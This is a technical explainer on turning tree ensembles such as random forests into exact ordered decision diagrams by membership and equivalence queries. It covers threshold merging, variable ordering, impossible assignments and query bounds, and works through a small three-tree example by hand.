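# Converting tree ensembles into exact decision diagrams by query learning, and whether the result can be inspected

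## Tree ensembles, decision diagrams and learning by queries

A tree ensemble is a classifier that combines many decision trees. The best-known kind is the random forest, in which each tree votes for a class and the class with the most votes wins. Random forests predict well, but their overall rule is hard to see because it depends on the combined votes of all the trees. The same rule can be written as a decision diagram, which is a single graph of yes/no tests whose branches may merge. A diagram is an exact copy of a forest if it gives the same class on every possible input, including inputs absent from any data.

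A program can build such a diagram from the known structure of the trees, which is called compilation. A learning algorithm can also build it without access to that structure, by feeding inputs to the forest, recording the classes it returns and querying whether its current guess is correct. The diagrams were developed largely in circuit design, where engineers need to know whether two circuits compute the same function. The learning method comes from the theory of what algorithms can learn from queries.

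### Trees and forests

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. The top node, called the root, holds a threshold condition such as "x is below 3". Whether the input meets the condition determines which of two branches to follow, and each branch leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds a class. A person can classify an input by following one path and ignoring the rest of the tree, and the tests along that path are the reason for the result.

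Leo Breiman, the statistician who gave random forests their name and standard form, recalls a study of delays in criminal trials in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001). He grew a large decision tree on Colorado court data and explained it to an assembly of the state's judges. One split set apart District N, where cases took longer. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on the way out he heard one judge tell another that he had known all along that District N was slow. The judge had picked up only one split, not the whole tree, but he had read it from a slide without help.

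A random forest gives this up for accuracy. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, grows each tree on a fresh sample drawn with replacement from the training data, and chooses the test at each node from a small random group of the features. The trees therefore differ, and each casts one vote. The gain can be large. In the comparison in *Statistical Modeling*, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of the test cases and a forest 3.4% on a data set of letters with 26 classes. The errors were 5.9% and 2.9% on a breast cancer data set. On diabetes data they were 25.3% and 24.2%, so the forest barely improved on the single tree.

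Why voting helps can be put in a formula. Let the margin on an input be the share of trees that vote for the right class minus the largest share that any wrong class receives. Let *s*, the strength of the forest, be the average margin, and let ρ̄ be the average correlation between the margins of different trees, roughly the degree to which they go wrong on the same inputs. For positive *s*, Breiman proves that the forest's error rate on new data, PE\*, obeys

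$$PE^* \le \frac{\bar{\rho}\,(1 - s^2)}{s^2}.$$

Breiman expects the bound to be loose but uses it as a guide. It suggests that good forests have strong trees that err in different places. Such trees have different rules, and the differences that make a forest accurate also make it hard to read. The same paper gives an extreme example, an artificial data set with ten classes and 1,000 yes/no inputs that each carry a little information. In one run the individual trees were wrong 60% of the time on average, while the forest of 2,000 such trees was wrong 2.8% of the time, so understanding one tree would not explain the forest's accuracy.

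Tracing how 100 trees vote on a single input is tedious but simple, since it means following 100 paths and counting the votes. Finding a general rule for all inputs is much harder. If each tree has ten leaves, there are 10^100 ways to pick one leaf from each, and each combination defines a candidate region of inputs with its own vote count. Most of these regions are empty because their tests contradict each other, but nobody can tell by eye which ones. Breiman calls untangling the vote of 100 trees "a Herculean task" and grades trees A+ for interpretability and forests F.

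One response is to summarise the forest, as Breiman did with variable importance, which shuffles the values of one variable among the examples and records how much the error rises. On the diabetes data, this method ranked variable 2 first, then variable 8, then variable 6. Yet a forest that used variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 reduced it only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. Variable 8 carried much the same information as variable 2, which the ranking did not show. LIME and Anchor, two popular tools that explain single decisions from outside the model, have a related weakness. Ji and Darwiche (2026) point out in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* that these tools give approximations with no formal guarantee. An exact diagram avoids the problem because it gives the same output as the forest on every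 input.

An exact conversion needs a precise definition of the ensemble's output, and "the class with the most votes" is not quite precise because votes can tie. When five trees split two, two and one among three classes, Ji and Darwiche let the input belong to both leading classes. Gossen and Steffen (2021), in *Algebraic aggregation of random forests*, instead fix an order of precedence among the classes, so that every input gets exactly one. The widely used library scikit-learn averages the trees' class probabilities instead of counting votes, as its *Ensemble methods* documentation explains. This can change the result. If three trees give class 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, a vote gives class 0 by two to one, while the average is about 0.57 and gives class 1.

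A forest of three trees, each with one test on either x or y, is small enough to work through by hand. The tests are a (x < 3), b (y < 3) and c (x < 5). The first tree votes for class 1 when a holds, the second when b fails, and the third when c holds; otherwise each votes for class 0. With three trees and two classes, there are no ties. An input with x = 4 and y = 7 fails a and b but meets c, so it gets two votes for class 1 and is assigned to that class. The full truth table over a, b and c has eight rows.

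| a (x below 3) | b (y below 3) | c (x below 5) | Votes for class 1 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 2 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |

Two of the rows, those with a true and c false, are impossible assignments: no number is below 3 without being below 5.

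### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that a node may have more than one parent. Formally, it is a directed graph without cycles. Each inner node tests a yes/no variable and has one outgoing edge per answer, and the end nodes, called sinks, carry the class labels. As in a tree, an input follows the edges that match its answers from the root to a sink, which gives its class label.

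Diagrams of this kind go back to C. Y. Lee in 1959 and Sheldon Akers in 1978. In this general form, the same function has many diagrams, and it can be hard to tell whether two diagrams represent the same function. Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) made them practical by requiring every path to test variables in one order, fixed in advance. A path may skip a variable but may not go back to an earlier one. With two sinks, the result is an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD).

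Two rules remove redundant nodes from an ordered diagram. If both edges of a node lead to the same place, its test is redundant, so the first rule deletes the node and redirects its incoming edges to that place. The second rule merges two nodes that test the same variable and have the same "yes" destination and the same "no" destination. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) lists three rules because it counts the merging of equal sinks separately. Each change may make another possible, so the rules are repeated until neither applies, which gives the reduced diagram.

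For the three-tree forest with the order a, b, c, the process starts from the complete tree that tests all three variables on every path, with seven inner nodes and eight leaves, one per row of the truth table. Merging equal leaves reduces the eight to two sinks. Of the four nodes that test c, the one reached when a fails and b holds always leads to class 0, and the one reached when a holds and b fails always leads to class 1, so both are removed. The other two both send "yes" to class 1 and "no" to class 0, so they merge, and no further reduction applies.

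The remaining diagram has four inner nodes and two sinks. The root tests a, and each outcome leads to a separate node for b. The path ends at class 0 if a fails and b holds, and at class 1 if a holds and b fails. If a and b both hold or both fail, the path continues to the single node for c, which leads to class 1 if c holds and class 0 if not.

The diagram makes the rule easy to state. The trees for a and b decide the class when they agree, and the tree for c matters only when they differ. The forest follows the same rule, but its three separate trees don't show it. The diagram also saves work. Gossen and Steffen stress that every tree in a forest must be evaluated before the votes can be counted, whereas two of the diagram's paths end after two tests. The difference in size is less striking, since the diagram has six nodes to the forest's nine but four tests to the forest's three.

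Bryant proves that, for a fixed order of the variables, every yes/no function has exactly one reduced diagram, and that every other ordered diagram for the same function has more nodes. The proof is by induction on the number of variables the function depends on. If it depends on none, the function is constant and its diagram is a single sink. Otherwise, setting the first variable it depends on to "no" or "yes" gives two simpler functions, each of which has a unique reduced diagram by the induction hypothesis. The root of the whole diagram must test that variable, since a test of any earlier variable would lead to the same function on both sides and the first rule would have deleted it. The two smaller diagrams hang below the root and share whatever parts they have in common, so the whole diagram is also unique. Bryant credits Fortune, Hopcroft and Schmidt with noticing this uniqueness in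 1978.

Because a function's reduced diagram is unique, two functions are the same exactly when their reduced diagrams match node for node. A function that can never give the answer 1 has a diagram consisting of the sink 0 alone. If a variable makes no difference to the function, no node tests it, however often it occurs in the formula or forest from which the diagram came. Uniqueness holds only for a fixed order of the variables, and a different order can give a diagram of a very different size. The diagram also covers every combination of yes/no answers, including those no real input can produce, so two classifiers that agree on every real input can still have different diagrams.

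All of this also applies to more than two classes. A multi-terminal diagram has one sink per class, and Nakamura (2024), in *Query Learning Algorithm for Ordered Multi-Terminal Binary Decision Diagrams*, notes that it still has a unique reduced form. Nakamura calls these diagrams OMTBDDs (ordered multi-terminal binary decision diagrams), while Gossen and Steffen call them ADDs (algebraic decision diagrams). *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (2022) treats multi-terminal and algebraic diagrams as the same thing, and for present purposes they are. As the word "algebraic" suggests, a program can add two diagrams together when their sinks hold numbers, which is useful for counting votes.

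### Learning by queries

The reduction above began with a complete truth table, which is practical only for very small forests. A forest with 40 different threshold conditions has 2^40 combinations of answers, over a trillion. The learning approach is meant to find the reduced diagram without writing out the table.

Its framework is exact learning, which Angluin (1988) set out in *Queries and Concept Learning*. A learner has to identify an unknown target set by putting questions to an oracle, which is any source that answers them correctly. Angluin studies six kinds of question, two of which matter here. A membership query asks whether a given element belongs to the target. An equivalence query asks whether a complete hypothesis is identical to the target. If it is not, the oracle returns a counterexample, an element that belongs to one but not the other. The learner cannot influence which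 counterexample it receives, and a correct method has to succeed with any of them.

Angluin uses poker as an example. The target is the set of all pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second, and a learner that doesn't know the rules might propose "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". The oracle could refute this with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, where the first hand fits the description but loses. It could also return an example from the target that the description misses, such as a first hand that has no pair but wins because of its queen.

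For a forest, the unknown target is the forest's rule, the elements are combinations of yes/no answers, and the reply to a membership query is a class. In the three-tree example, the query "a yes, b no, c yes" gets the reply "class 1". If the learner then proposes a diagram with a single test, class 1 if a holds and class 0 if not, it disagrees with the truth table in two rows. One is "a no, b no, c yes", which includes the input x = 4, y = 7. The other is "a yes, b yes, c no", an impossible assignment. An oracle that works on the table may return either row, and a learner that gets the second will then correct its diagram for a case that cannot arise.

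Nakamura's learner follows this pattern. It starts with a simple diagram and asks whether it equals the target. If it doesn't, the learner uses the counterexample and further membership queries to enlarge the diagram, then asks again. It repeats this until the answer is yes, which means the diagram is correct on every combination. Angluin's standard requires the learner's single final output to equal the target. Probably approximately correct learning, a weaker standard, requires only that, with high probability, the output differs from the target on few of the inputs likely to occur.

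A membership query to a forest takes one run of the forest. An equivalence query is much harder to answer because it covers all inputs at once, and Nakamura writes that an oracle for it "cannot be realized easily". Any claim that a learned diagram is exact depends on the equivalence query having been answered correctly.

*Learning with the Aid of an Oracle* (Tamon, 2014) defines an efficient learner in query learning as one whose running time and number of queries grow at most polynomially, that is, like a fixed power, in the number of variables and the size of the target's smallest representation. For decision diagrams, that size is the size of the reduced diagram. If a forest's reduced diagram has a billion nodes, a learner that needs billions of queries to find it can still count as efficient.

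### Checkable and readable

Someone inspecting a forest may want its diagram to be checkable or readable. A model is checkable if a computer can answer questions about all its inputs in time polynomial in the model's size. It is readable if a person can follow it and use it to predict its output.

Uniqueness matters for inspection by a program. When Bryant writes that many properties of a function become "easily testable" once its diagram exists, he means testable by a program. Ji and Darwiche likewise compile forests into graphs from which a program can work out which features fix a decision and how few of them would have to change to reverse it. The size of the diagram is no obstacle in principle, because Bryant's algorithms take time proportional to the sizes of the graphs they work on. A computer can routinely handle a diagram with a million nodes, although no person could follow it.

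A model can also be readable but, as far as anyone knows, not checkable. An admissions checklist might have 200 lines, each of the form "at least one of these three things is true", and require an applicant to satisfy every line. Anyone can work out by hand whether a given applicant passes, so the checklist is readable, at least in the sense that a person can predict its output. But deciding whether any applicant could pass is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and every known method for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

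Claims that exact diagrams can be inspected often mean that people can read them. Gossen and Steffen describe their diagrams as being as easy to understand as common decision trees. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025), which applies similar graphs to automatic controllers, argues that shared branches reduce both size and cognitive load. Sharing does make a diagram smaller, but it also allows a node to have many parents. A reader looking at such a node cannot tell which tests led to it, whereas each node in a tree is reached by only one path. The node for c in the three-tree example has two parents, which causes no difficulty. How well people can read a diagram with hundreds of such nodes is an empirical question that the uniqueness theorem does not address.

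## Turning numerical tests into ordered yes/no variables

Decision diagrams test yes/no variables, but most forests take numbers as input. Before a query learner can start, a program has to describe each input as a finite list of yes/no variables in a fixed order. The threshold conditions in the trees are the natural choice, because two inputs that satisfy exactly the same conditions follow the same path in every tree and get the same class.

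Nakamura collects the distinct conditions from all the trees, merges some of them, assigns a yes/no variable to each remaining condition, and orders the variables. This preparation uses the thresholds and the positions of the tests within the trees, so the conversion requires access to the trees even though the learner needs only the forest's answers.

### Merging similar conditions

Forests contain many nearly identical thresholds because each tree grows on its own sample and places its thresholds midway between neighbouring values in that sample. In *Simplification of Forest Classifiers and Regressors by Sharing Branching Conditions*, Nakamura and Sakurada (2022) give the example of a tree that can split at 4 because its sample has the values 1, 7 and 8, and another that can split at 5 because its sample has 1, 2 and 8. Their algorithm Min_DBN, first published in 2019, replaces such near-duplicates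 with shared thresholds. One purpose was to make hardware compact, since trees that share a condition can also share the circuit that tests it.

For each node of each tree, Min_DBN finds the training examples that reach the node. Their values determine how far the threshold can move before any of them takes the other branch. If the nearest values on either side are 2 and 6, the threshold can lie anywhere in the interval between them. The task for each feature is then to find the smallest set of thresholds with at least one in every node's interval.

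Min_DBN sorts the intervals by their lower ends and goes through them once, adding each to the current group as long as all the intervals in the group share a common stretch. When the next interval begins beyond that stretch, the algorithm places a threshold in the middle of the stretch and starts a new group. This gives the fewest possible thresholds, because the interval that ends first in each group ends before the next group begins. These intervals, one per group, therefore do not overlap, and each needs its own threshold.

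Nakamura applied Min_DBN to forests of 100 trees. The counts below are averages over five training runs per data set.

| Data set | Features | Conditions before merging | Conditions after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 104 | 43.6 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1,420 | 594 |
| Gene expression | 20,531 | 1,920 | 1,840 |
| Wine quality (white) | 11 | 7,290 | 1,400 |
| Robot navigation | 24 | 9,900 | 3,140 |
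| Waveform | 40 | 32,500 | 5,870 |

Merging hardly helps with the gene expression data, which have so many features that few conditions test the same one. The waveform forests keep only 18% of their conditions, which is also the median for random forests across the 21 data sets that Nakamura and Sakurada tried.

Merging preserves the path of every training example through every tree, and therefore its class, but it can change the class of other inputs. Suppose the training data for the three-tree forest include inputs with x = 2 and x = 6 but none in between. The conditions a (x < 3) and c (x < 5) then separate the same examples, and Min_DBN replaces both with x < 4. The first and third trees now always agree and outvote the second, so the class depends on x < 4 alone. As a result, the input x = 4, y = 7 moves from class 1 to class 0.

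Merging also changes predictions on real data. The accuracies that Nakamura and Sakurada report imply that, after merging, the waveform forests classified about 18 more of the 5,000 test examples correctly and the breast cancer forests one more of 569, so at least that many predictions changed. Accuracy improved slightly, but any changed prediction is an error in an exact copy. Nakamura's counts after merging match those from this strict version of Min_DBN, in which no training example may change its path. Looser versions merge more by letting a set share of examples change branches at each node or leaving some thresholds outside their intervals, so they don't guarantee the same predictions even on the training examples.

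Merging the conditions therefore loses exactness to the original forest before learning starts, because the learner's target is the merged forest. A diagram exact for the original forest would have to keep all the distinct conditions, which for the waveform data means 32,500 variables instead of 5,870.

### Choosing the order

The order of the variables can make an exponential difference to the size of the diagram, and Nakamura's learner needs the order in advance. The heuristic derives this order from the trees, where tree learning chose the tests near the root first. For every pair of conditions p and q, it counts how often a node that tests p is anywhere above a node that tests q, over all the trees, and how often the reverse holds. If p is above q more often, it draws an arrow from p to q, weighted by the difference between the two counts.

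If the arrows contain no cycle, the program orders the conditions so that every arrow points forward. Often there is a cycle, and then no such order exists, so the program deletes arrows, lightest first, until one does. For example, if the arrows run from p to q with weight 5, from q to r with weight 4 and from r to p with weight 1, the program deletes the arrow from r to p and gets the order p, q, r. Because it chooses arrows by weight alone, it may also delete light arrows that belong to no cycle.

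This rule of thumb guarantees nothing about the diagram's size. It gives no basis for ordering the tests in the three-tree forest, where each tree has a single test and no test stands above another. It also ignores what the conditions mean, so "x is below 3" and "x is below 5" may be far apart in the order. Nakamura lists both the choice of yes/no variables and their order as areas for improvement.

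### Impossible assignments

The diagram treats the conditions as independent variables, even though the answers to conditions on the same feature depend on each other. A feature's k thresholds divide its range into k + 1 intervals, so only k + 1 of the 2^k combinations of answers can occur. In the three-tree forest, x has two thresholds and y has one, which allows 3 × 2 = 6 of the 8 rows in the truth table. The share of combinations that can occur shrinks quickly as the number of conditions grows. The breast cancer forests have 594 merged conditions spread over 30 features, which give about 10^179 combinations, of which fewer than 10^40 can occur.

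The impossible rows can add unnecessary tests to the diagram. In the plain diagram for the three-tree forest, an input that meets both a and b is still tested for c, although c must then hold and the class must be 1. The class is also 1 when a holds and b fails, so the diagram tests b after a "yes" at the root only because of the impossible assignment "a true, c false".

Without that test, a "yes" at the root leads straight to class 1, and the diagram has five nodes instead of six. The rule is also simpler in terms of the original numbers. The class is 1 if x is below 3, or if x is below 5 and y is at least 3.

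### Removing impossible paths

When a program combines the trees in a forest while treating their conditions as independent, it produces paths that contradict themselves, even though no single tree has such a path (Gossen and Steffen 2019, *Large Random Forests*). Gossen and Steffen remove these paths with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions can hold together. This is very hard or even undecidable for some kinds of condition, but it takes polynomial time for thresholds, because it is enough to check that the answers so far leave some range of values open for each feature.

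Gossen and Steffen apply the removal while they are adding trees to the diagram. If they left it to the end, the intermediate diagrams would grow so large that the method would hardly get beyond 100 trees on the iris data.

*Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* describes a similar procedure in full. It converts a single decision tree that reproduces an automatic controller's decisions into a predicate decision diagram, which has numerical conditions at its nodes. A program first assigns a yes/no variable to every condition in the tree and rebuilds the tree from the leaves up as a reduced ordered diagram. The initial variable order follows the tree level by level. The program then tries to shrink the diagram by swapping neighbouring variables in the order, a method known as sifting.

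The program next removes impossible paths. It walks down from the root, recording the answers so far. At each node it checks whether "yes" and "no" are both compatible with the record. If only one is, it drops the test and continues along that branch. In the three-tree diagram, the path "a yes, b yes" reaches c with x already recorded as below 3. The answer to c cannot be "no", so the path goes directly to class 1. Both branches of that test of b now lead to class 1, so the ordinary reduction rule deletes the test.

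Removing impossible paths cut the number of decision nodes from 496,033 to 73,139 in the largest diagram tested in the paper, but raised it from 55 to 56 in another. The number can rise because paths with different earlier answers can share a node, and after removal they may need separate continuations. Sifting has to come before removal because sifting treats the conditions as independent and can bring impossible paths back.

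A controller's table covers only some states. In the pipeline's last step, the program may change the output for any state outside the table if that makes the diagram smaller. This care-set reduction cut one diagram from 3,828 decision nodes to 1,200. Like Min_DBN, it guarantees the same outputs only on the given data.

Removing impossible paths doesn't change the class of any real input, but it means the reduced diagram is no longer unique. In an example adapted from the same paper, one diagram tests x > 0 and outputs B if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, it tests x > 2 and outputs A for yes and B for no. A second diagram tests only x > 2, with the same two outputs. Both follow the same variable order, and neither has an impossible path or a node that Bryant's rules would remove. The two diagrams give the same output for every number but have different nodes, so a program can no longer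 tell whether two diagrams represent the same rule by comparing them node for node.

Gossen and Steffen explain the reason in their 2021 journal article by separating a condition's symbolic meaning, as a free yes/no variable, from its concrete meaning, as a test on a number. The uniqueness theorem covers only the symbolic meaning. With removal, their result can depend on the order in which they add the trees. In their 2019 paper, they nonetheless say that the diagrams are minimal and cannot be reduced further without changing the rule. Removal alone cannot ensure this, as the test of x > 0 shows, and in the 2021 article they describe their treatment of dependent conditions as heuristic.

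### One variable for each feature

Another remedy is to avoid creating impossible assignments. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (Choi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses the thresholds to divide each feature into intervals and treats the intervals as the values of one variable. In the three-tree forest, x then has three values (below 3, from 3 to below 5, and 5 or more) and y has two. All six combinations are possible, and Bryant's argument for uniqueness also applies to diagrams whose nodes have more than two branches.

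The drawback is that the nodes are wide. The merged waveform forests average almost 150 thresholds per feature, so a node could have nearly 150 branches. Standard diagram software and Nakamura's learner are also built for yes/no variables, so the intervals would have to be encoded in yes/no form again.

Choi and colleagues examine several encodings, including a prefix encoding with one variable for each interval after the first. Each variable is "yes" if the value lies in that interval or a higher one. These variables are the threshold conditions with the answers reversed, so they again allow impossible assignments unless an extra constraint rules them out.

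In their highest-bit encoding, the last variable set to "yes" determines the interval, regardless of the earlier ones. Applied to thresholds, this means that when answers contradict each other, the highest threshold marked as reached determines the interval. The assignment "a true, c false" marks x as both below 3 and at least 5, so it counts as "5 or more" and gets class 0. Every assignment now gets the class of a real input, which keeps the reduced diagram unique for a given variable order. For the three-tree forest, the diagram again has five nodes, but they are arranged differently. A "yes" at the root leads to a test of c that the "no" side also uses.

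That diagram still contains the impossible path from a "yes" at a to a "no" at c, and the rule is not guaranteed to shrink larger diagrams. Choi and colleagues also reject both encodings for computing explanations. They prefer one yes/no variable per interval, which takes one more variable per feature than using one per threshold.

Nakamura's procedure includes none of these remedies. After the conversion, each tree tests yes/no variables and returns a class for any assignment, possible or not, and the learner cannot tell which assignments are possible. It tries to learn the function on all 2^m assignments of the m variables, so for the three-tree forest an exact learner would return the plain diagram with six nodes. A program could remove the impossible paths from that diagram afterwards.

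## How the learner builds the diagram node by node

Once the yes/no variables are in a fixed order, an assignment is a string of bits. With the order a, b, c and 1 for "yes", the string 011 means that a is false and b and c are true. The forest returns a class for any string. Nakamura's algorithm QLearn-OMTBDD uses these classes and a series of counterexamples to reconstruct the reduced diagram one node at a time. Most of its ideas come from earlier work on how to learn automata.

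### From automata to diagrams

A finite automaton reads a string letter by letter, moving from one state to another with each letter. The state in which it stops determines whether it accepts the string. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) showed that membership and equivalence queries are enough to identify any such machine exactly. The learner cannot see the states, so it names each one by a string that leads to it. To tell states apart, it attaches the same ending to two strings. If the answers differ, the original strings must lead to different states.

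The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* work through an automaton that counts occurrences of one letter modulo 4 and accepts when the count is 3. The learner's first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything. The counterexample, the letter three times in a row, reveals a second state. The new hypothesis still rejects everything, so the same string is again a counterexample and reveals a third state. Membership queries alone then reveal the fourth, and the resulting hypothesis is correct.

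Later work made this more efficient. A counterexample may be long, with only one point that reveals a new state. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) credits Rivest and Schapire with the method for finding that point using a number of queries logarithmic in the counterexample's length. Angluin's learner keeps its answers in a table, which Kearns and Vazirani replaced with a classification tree in their 1994 textbook.

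An ordered decision diagram is close to an automaton that reads a string of *m* bits, but the automaton has to read every bit, while the diagram can skip variables that no longer matter. For the three-tree forest, the automaton needs seven states and the diagram needs six nodes. The extra state comes after the prefix 10, where the class is already certain but the automaton still has to read c. In a larger diagram, an edge that skips 1,000 variables can correspond to a chain of about 1,000 states.

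*Learning Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Gavaldà and Guijarro, 1995) extends Angluin's method to diagrams with two sinks. Its algorithm finds the smallest diagram for a given variable order in polynomial time, and the paper also proves hardness results for learners with less information. *An Efficient Exact Learning Algorithm for Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Nakamura, 1997; full journal version 2005) uses classification trees to cut the number of membership queries by a factor of *m*. QLearn-OMTBDD (2024) extends Nakamura's algorithm to any number of classes.

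### Telling nodes apart

The learner names each node by an access string, a string of answers whose path arrives exactly at that node. In the diagram for the three-tree forest, the prefixes 00 and 11 both reach the node for c, so either can name it. The prefix 01 reaches no node, because its path has jumped past c to class 0. The empty string names the root, and complete strings such as 111 name the sinks.

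The learner must also be able to work out which known node, if any, any given prefix reaches. For each prefix length, it keeps a classification tree whose tests are membership queries. The two kinds of test correspond to Bryant's two reduction rules.

Reduction keeps a node only if, for some ending, changing the answer at that node changes the class. In a *twin test*, the learner attaches such an ending to a prefix, first as it is and then with its first bit flipped, and compares the two resulting classes with the pair recorded for a known node. For the node c, the endings are 0 and 1, and the recorded pair is "class 0, class 1". The prefix 00 passes because 000 is in class 0 and 001 is in class 1. The prefix 01 fails because 010 and 011 are both in class 0.

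Several nodes that test the same variable may have the same recorded pair. Reduction keeps them separate only if some ending gives them different classes, and a *single test* appends that ending to the prefix and makes one query. The tree applies the twin tests to a prefix in turn until the prefix passes one, and any single tests below that one then identify the node. If the prefix fails every twin test, the tree returns "no node". Sinks have no variable to flip, so their tree uses only single tests with an empty ending, which query the class.

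Nakamura keeps twin tests binary even when there are more than two classes, so each test checks only whether the result equals the recorded value. A natural alternative would be to give the tree a branch for each of the many pairs a test can produce. Binary tests can make the trees deeper, but adding a node takes less work because only one leaf has to change. In an earlier preprint, Nakamura had given the tests more branches, and one update could then add several nodes at once.

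Until the learner has found every node, the trees are incomplete and may classify a prefix that reaches an undiscovered node as "no node", or as a known node that passes the same tests. They never assign a node to a prefix that reaches none in the target diagram. The next variable makes no difference after such a prefix, so both halves of a twin test give the same class. Every recorded pair consists of two different classes, so the prefix fails every test.

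### What a counterexample reveals

A hypothesis is a diagram made of the nodes found so far. Each edge stores a string of answers, one for the variable tested at its upper end and one for each variable it skips. The learner can use these strings to write out a complete assignment for any path.

When a counterexample arrives, the learner follows its path through the hypothesis. At each node on the path, it can replace the part of the counterexample already read with the node's access string and keep the rest. If the hypothesis were right, this would not change the class the forest gives, because both prefixes would lead to the same node. At the root, nothing has been replaced, so the forest gives the counterexample's correct class. By the sink, the sink's access string has replaced the whole counterexample, and the class the forest gives that string is the hypothesis's wrong answer for the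 counterexample.

The class must therefore change between two adjacent nodes somewhere along the path. The learner finds one such change by binary search. It queries the string for a node in the middle of the path and keeps the upper or lower half, depending on whether the class is still correct. The path has at most *m* edges, so this takes at most ⌈log₂ *m*⌉ queries, where the brackets mean rounding up.

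One more query shows what is wrong between the two neighbouring nodes, p and q. The query joins the access string of p, the string stored for the edge from p to q, and the rest of the counterexample, in that order.

If this string gets the correct class, the hypothesis has treated two different nodes as one, because the route through p and the access string of q give different classes with the same ending. The learner splits q and names the new node by the route through p. In Nakamura's worked example, with eight variables and three classes, the prefixes 0110 and 1010 pass the same twin test, so the hypothesis sends both to one node. With the ending 1010, however, the first gives class 1 and the second gives class 0.

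If the string gets a different class, the error is in the edge. The string differs from the last correct one only in the answers that the edge stores, so the target must test one of the variables that the hypothesis skips. A second binary search varies how many of these answers are replaced until it finds a single answer whose change alters the class. The learner inserts a branching node at that point.

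In both cases the new node exists in the target and differs from every node already found. When the learner splits q, the classification tree has already assigned the new prefix to q. The tree assigns a node only to prefixes that reach one, so the new prefix must reach a real node. The ending from the counterexample separates that node from q, and earlier tests in the tree separate it from the other known nodes. When the learner adds a branching node, the changed bit proves that the variable matters after that prefix. The tree had classified the prefix as "no node", so it cannot lead to any of the known nodes.

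The learner then repairs the edges. After a split, some of the other edges into q may need to lead to the new node instead. After an insertion, edges that pass over the new node's level may need to stop there. The learner checks each of these edges with the new test. To find where an edge out of the new node leads, it extends the node's access string one bit at a time and looks up each extended string in the classification tree for that length, until a tree matches the string to a node.

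### The learner on the three-tree forest

On the three-tree forest, the learner needs six equivalence queries if the oracle returns the counterexamples below. Other counterexamples could change the order in which it finds the nodes, but the final diagram would be the same.

| Hypothesis | Counterexample | Correct class | Nodes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always class 0 | 111 | 1 | Sink for class 1 |
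| Always class 1 | 010 | 0 | Node for c, then sink for class 0 |
| Class 1 if c holds | 011 | 0 | Root, which tests a |
| Class 1 if a and c both hold | 001 | 1 | Node for b after a "no" at the root |
| Class 1 if c holds, unless a fails and b holds | 100 | 1 | Node for b after a "yes" at the root |
| The complete diagram | none | | |

After the first counterexample, the hypothesis has one sink, named 111, and a placeholder at the top that tests nothing. A single edge joins them and stores the string 111. The second counterexample, 010, shows that a test is missing along this edge. Replacing the bits of 010 with those of 111, one at a time from left to right, gives 010, 110, 110 and 111. The middle two are the same because 010 and 111 both have a 1 in second place. The classes of the four strings are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the class changes when the last bit does, and the prefix 11 must reach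 a node that tests c.

The learner has found only one sink so far, so both edges of the new node lead to class 1. The hypothesis still misclassifies 010, so the learner can reuse this counterexample without another equivalence query. This time the path passes through the node for c, where the string becomes 110. The forest puts 110 in class 0, but the edge leads to the class 1 sink. The learner splits that sink, labels the new one 110, and now has the rule "class 1 if c holds".

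That rule gives 011 the wrong class. Replacing the first two answers in 011 with the access string 11 gives 111 and changes the class from 0 to 1. The two strings differ only in the answer to a, so the class depends on a and the placeholder becomes a real root. The learner then tries the prefixes 0, 01 and 011 to find where the root's "no" edge ends. It has no node for b yet, and 01 fails the twin test for c, so the edge goes directly to class 0.

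The next counterexample, 001, is the string for the earlier input x = 4, y = 7. The edge from the root to class 0 stores 011, which differs from 001 only in the answer to b, so the learner adds a node for b after the prefix 0. The "yes" edge from this node leads to class 0, as before. To find where the "no" edge leads, the learner runs the twin test for c on the prefix 00. The prefix passes, so the edge leads to the node named 11. The two paths now share that node, although the learner has never seen them meet in the target.

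The hypothesis is now the five-node diagram that the highest-bit encoding produces, and it is wrong only on the impossible assignment 100. The oracle still returns this assignment as a counterexample, so the learner adds a second node for b. The sixth hypothesis is the complete reduced diagram.

By then the learner has queried the class of all eight rows in the truth table. Counting repeats, it has made about 30 membership queries.

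### How many queries the learner needs

Nakamura proves that, for a reduced diagram with *n* nodes on *m* variables, where *n* is at least 3, QLearn-OMTBDD finds the exact diagram with at most *n* equivalence queries and fewer than

$$2n\left(\lceil \log_2 m \rceil + 2n\right)$$

membership queries. The condition on *n* excludes only forests that always give the same class, since any other diagram has at least two sinks and a test. A forest that always gives class 1 has a diagram with one node but takes two equivalence queries, because the learner begins with class 0.

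Once the learner has found *n* nodes, its hypothesis is the target. All the nodes are correct at that point, so the proof only has to show that every edge leads to the right one. An edge cannot run past its true destination, because the access string of its upper node, extended along the edge, would reach a known node on the way, and the learner would have recognised that node using the classification tree for that length. An edge cannot stop too early either, because the trees never assign a node to a prefix that has none. If an edge stops at the right level, the tree for that level gives the right node.

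The learner makes at most *n* equivalence queries to build a diagram with *n* nodes. It starts with one sink and adds one node per update, so it needs *n* − 1 updates. It makes two equivalence queries before the first update. It makes none immediately after that update, because the hypothesis still gives every input the same class and the old counterexample still refutes it. Each of the other *n* − 2 updates leads to at most one more query. The three-tree example reaches the limit, with six queries for six nodes. Nakamura's worked example has ten nodes but takes only eight queries, because three of its seven counterexamples each reveal two nodes.

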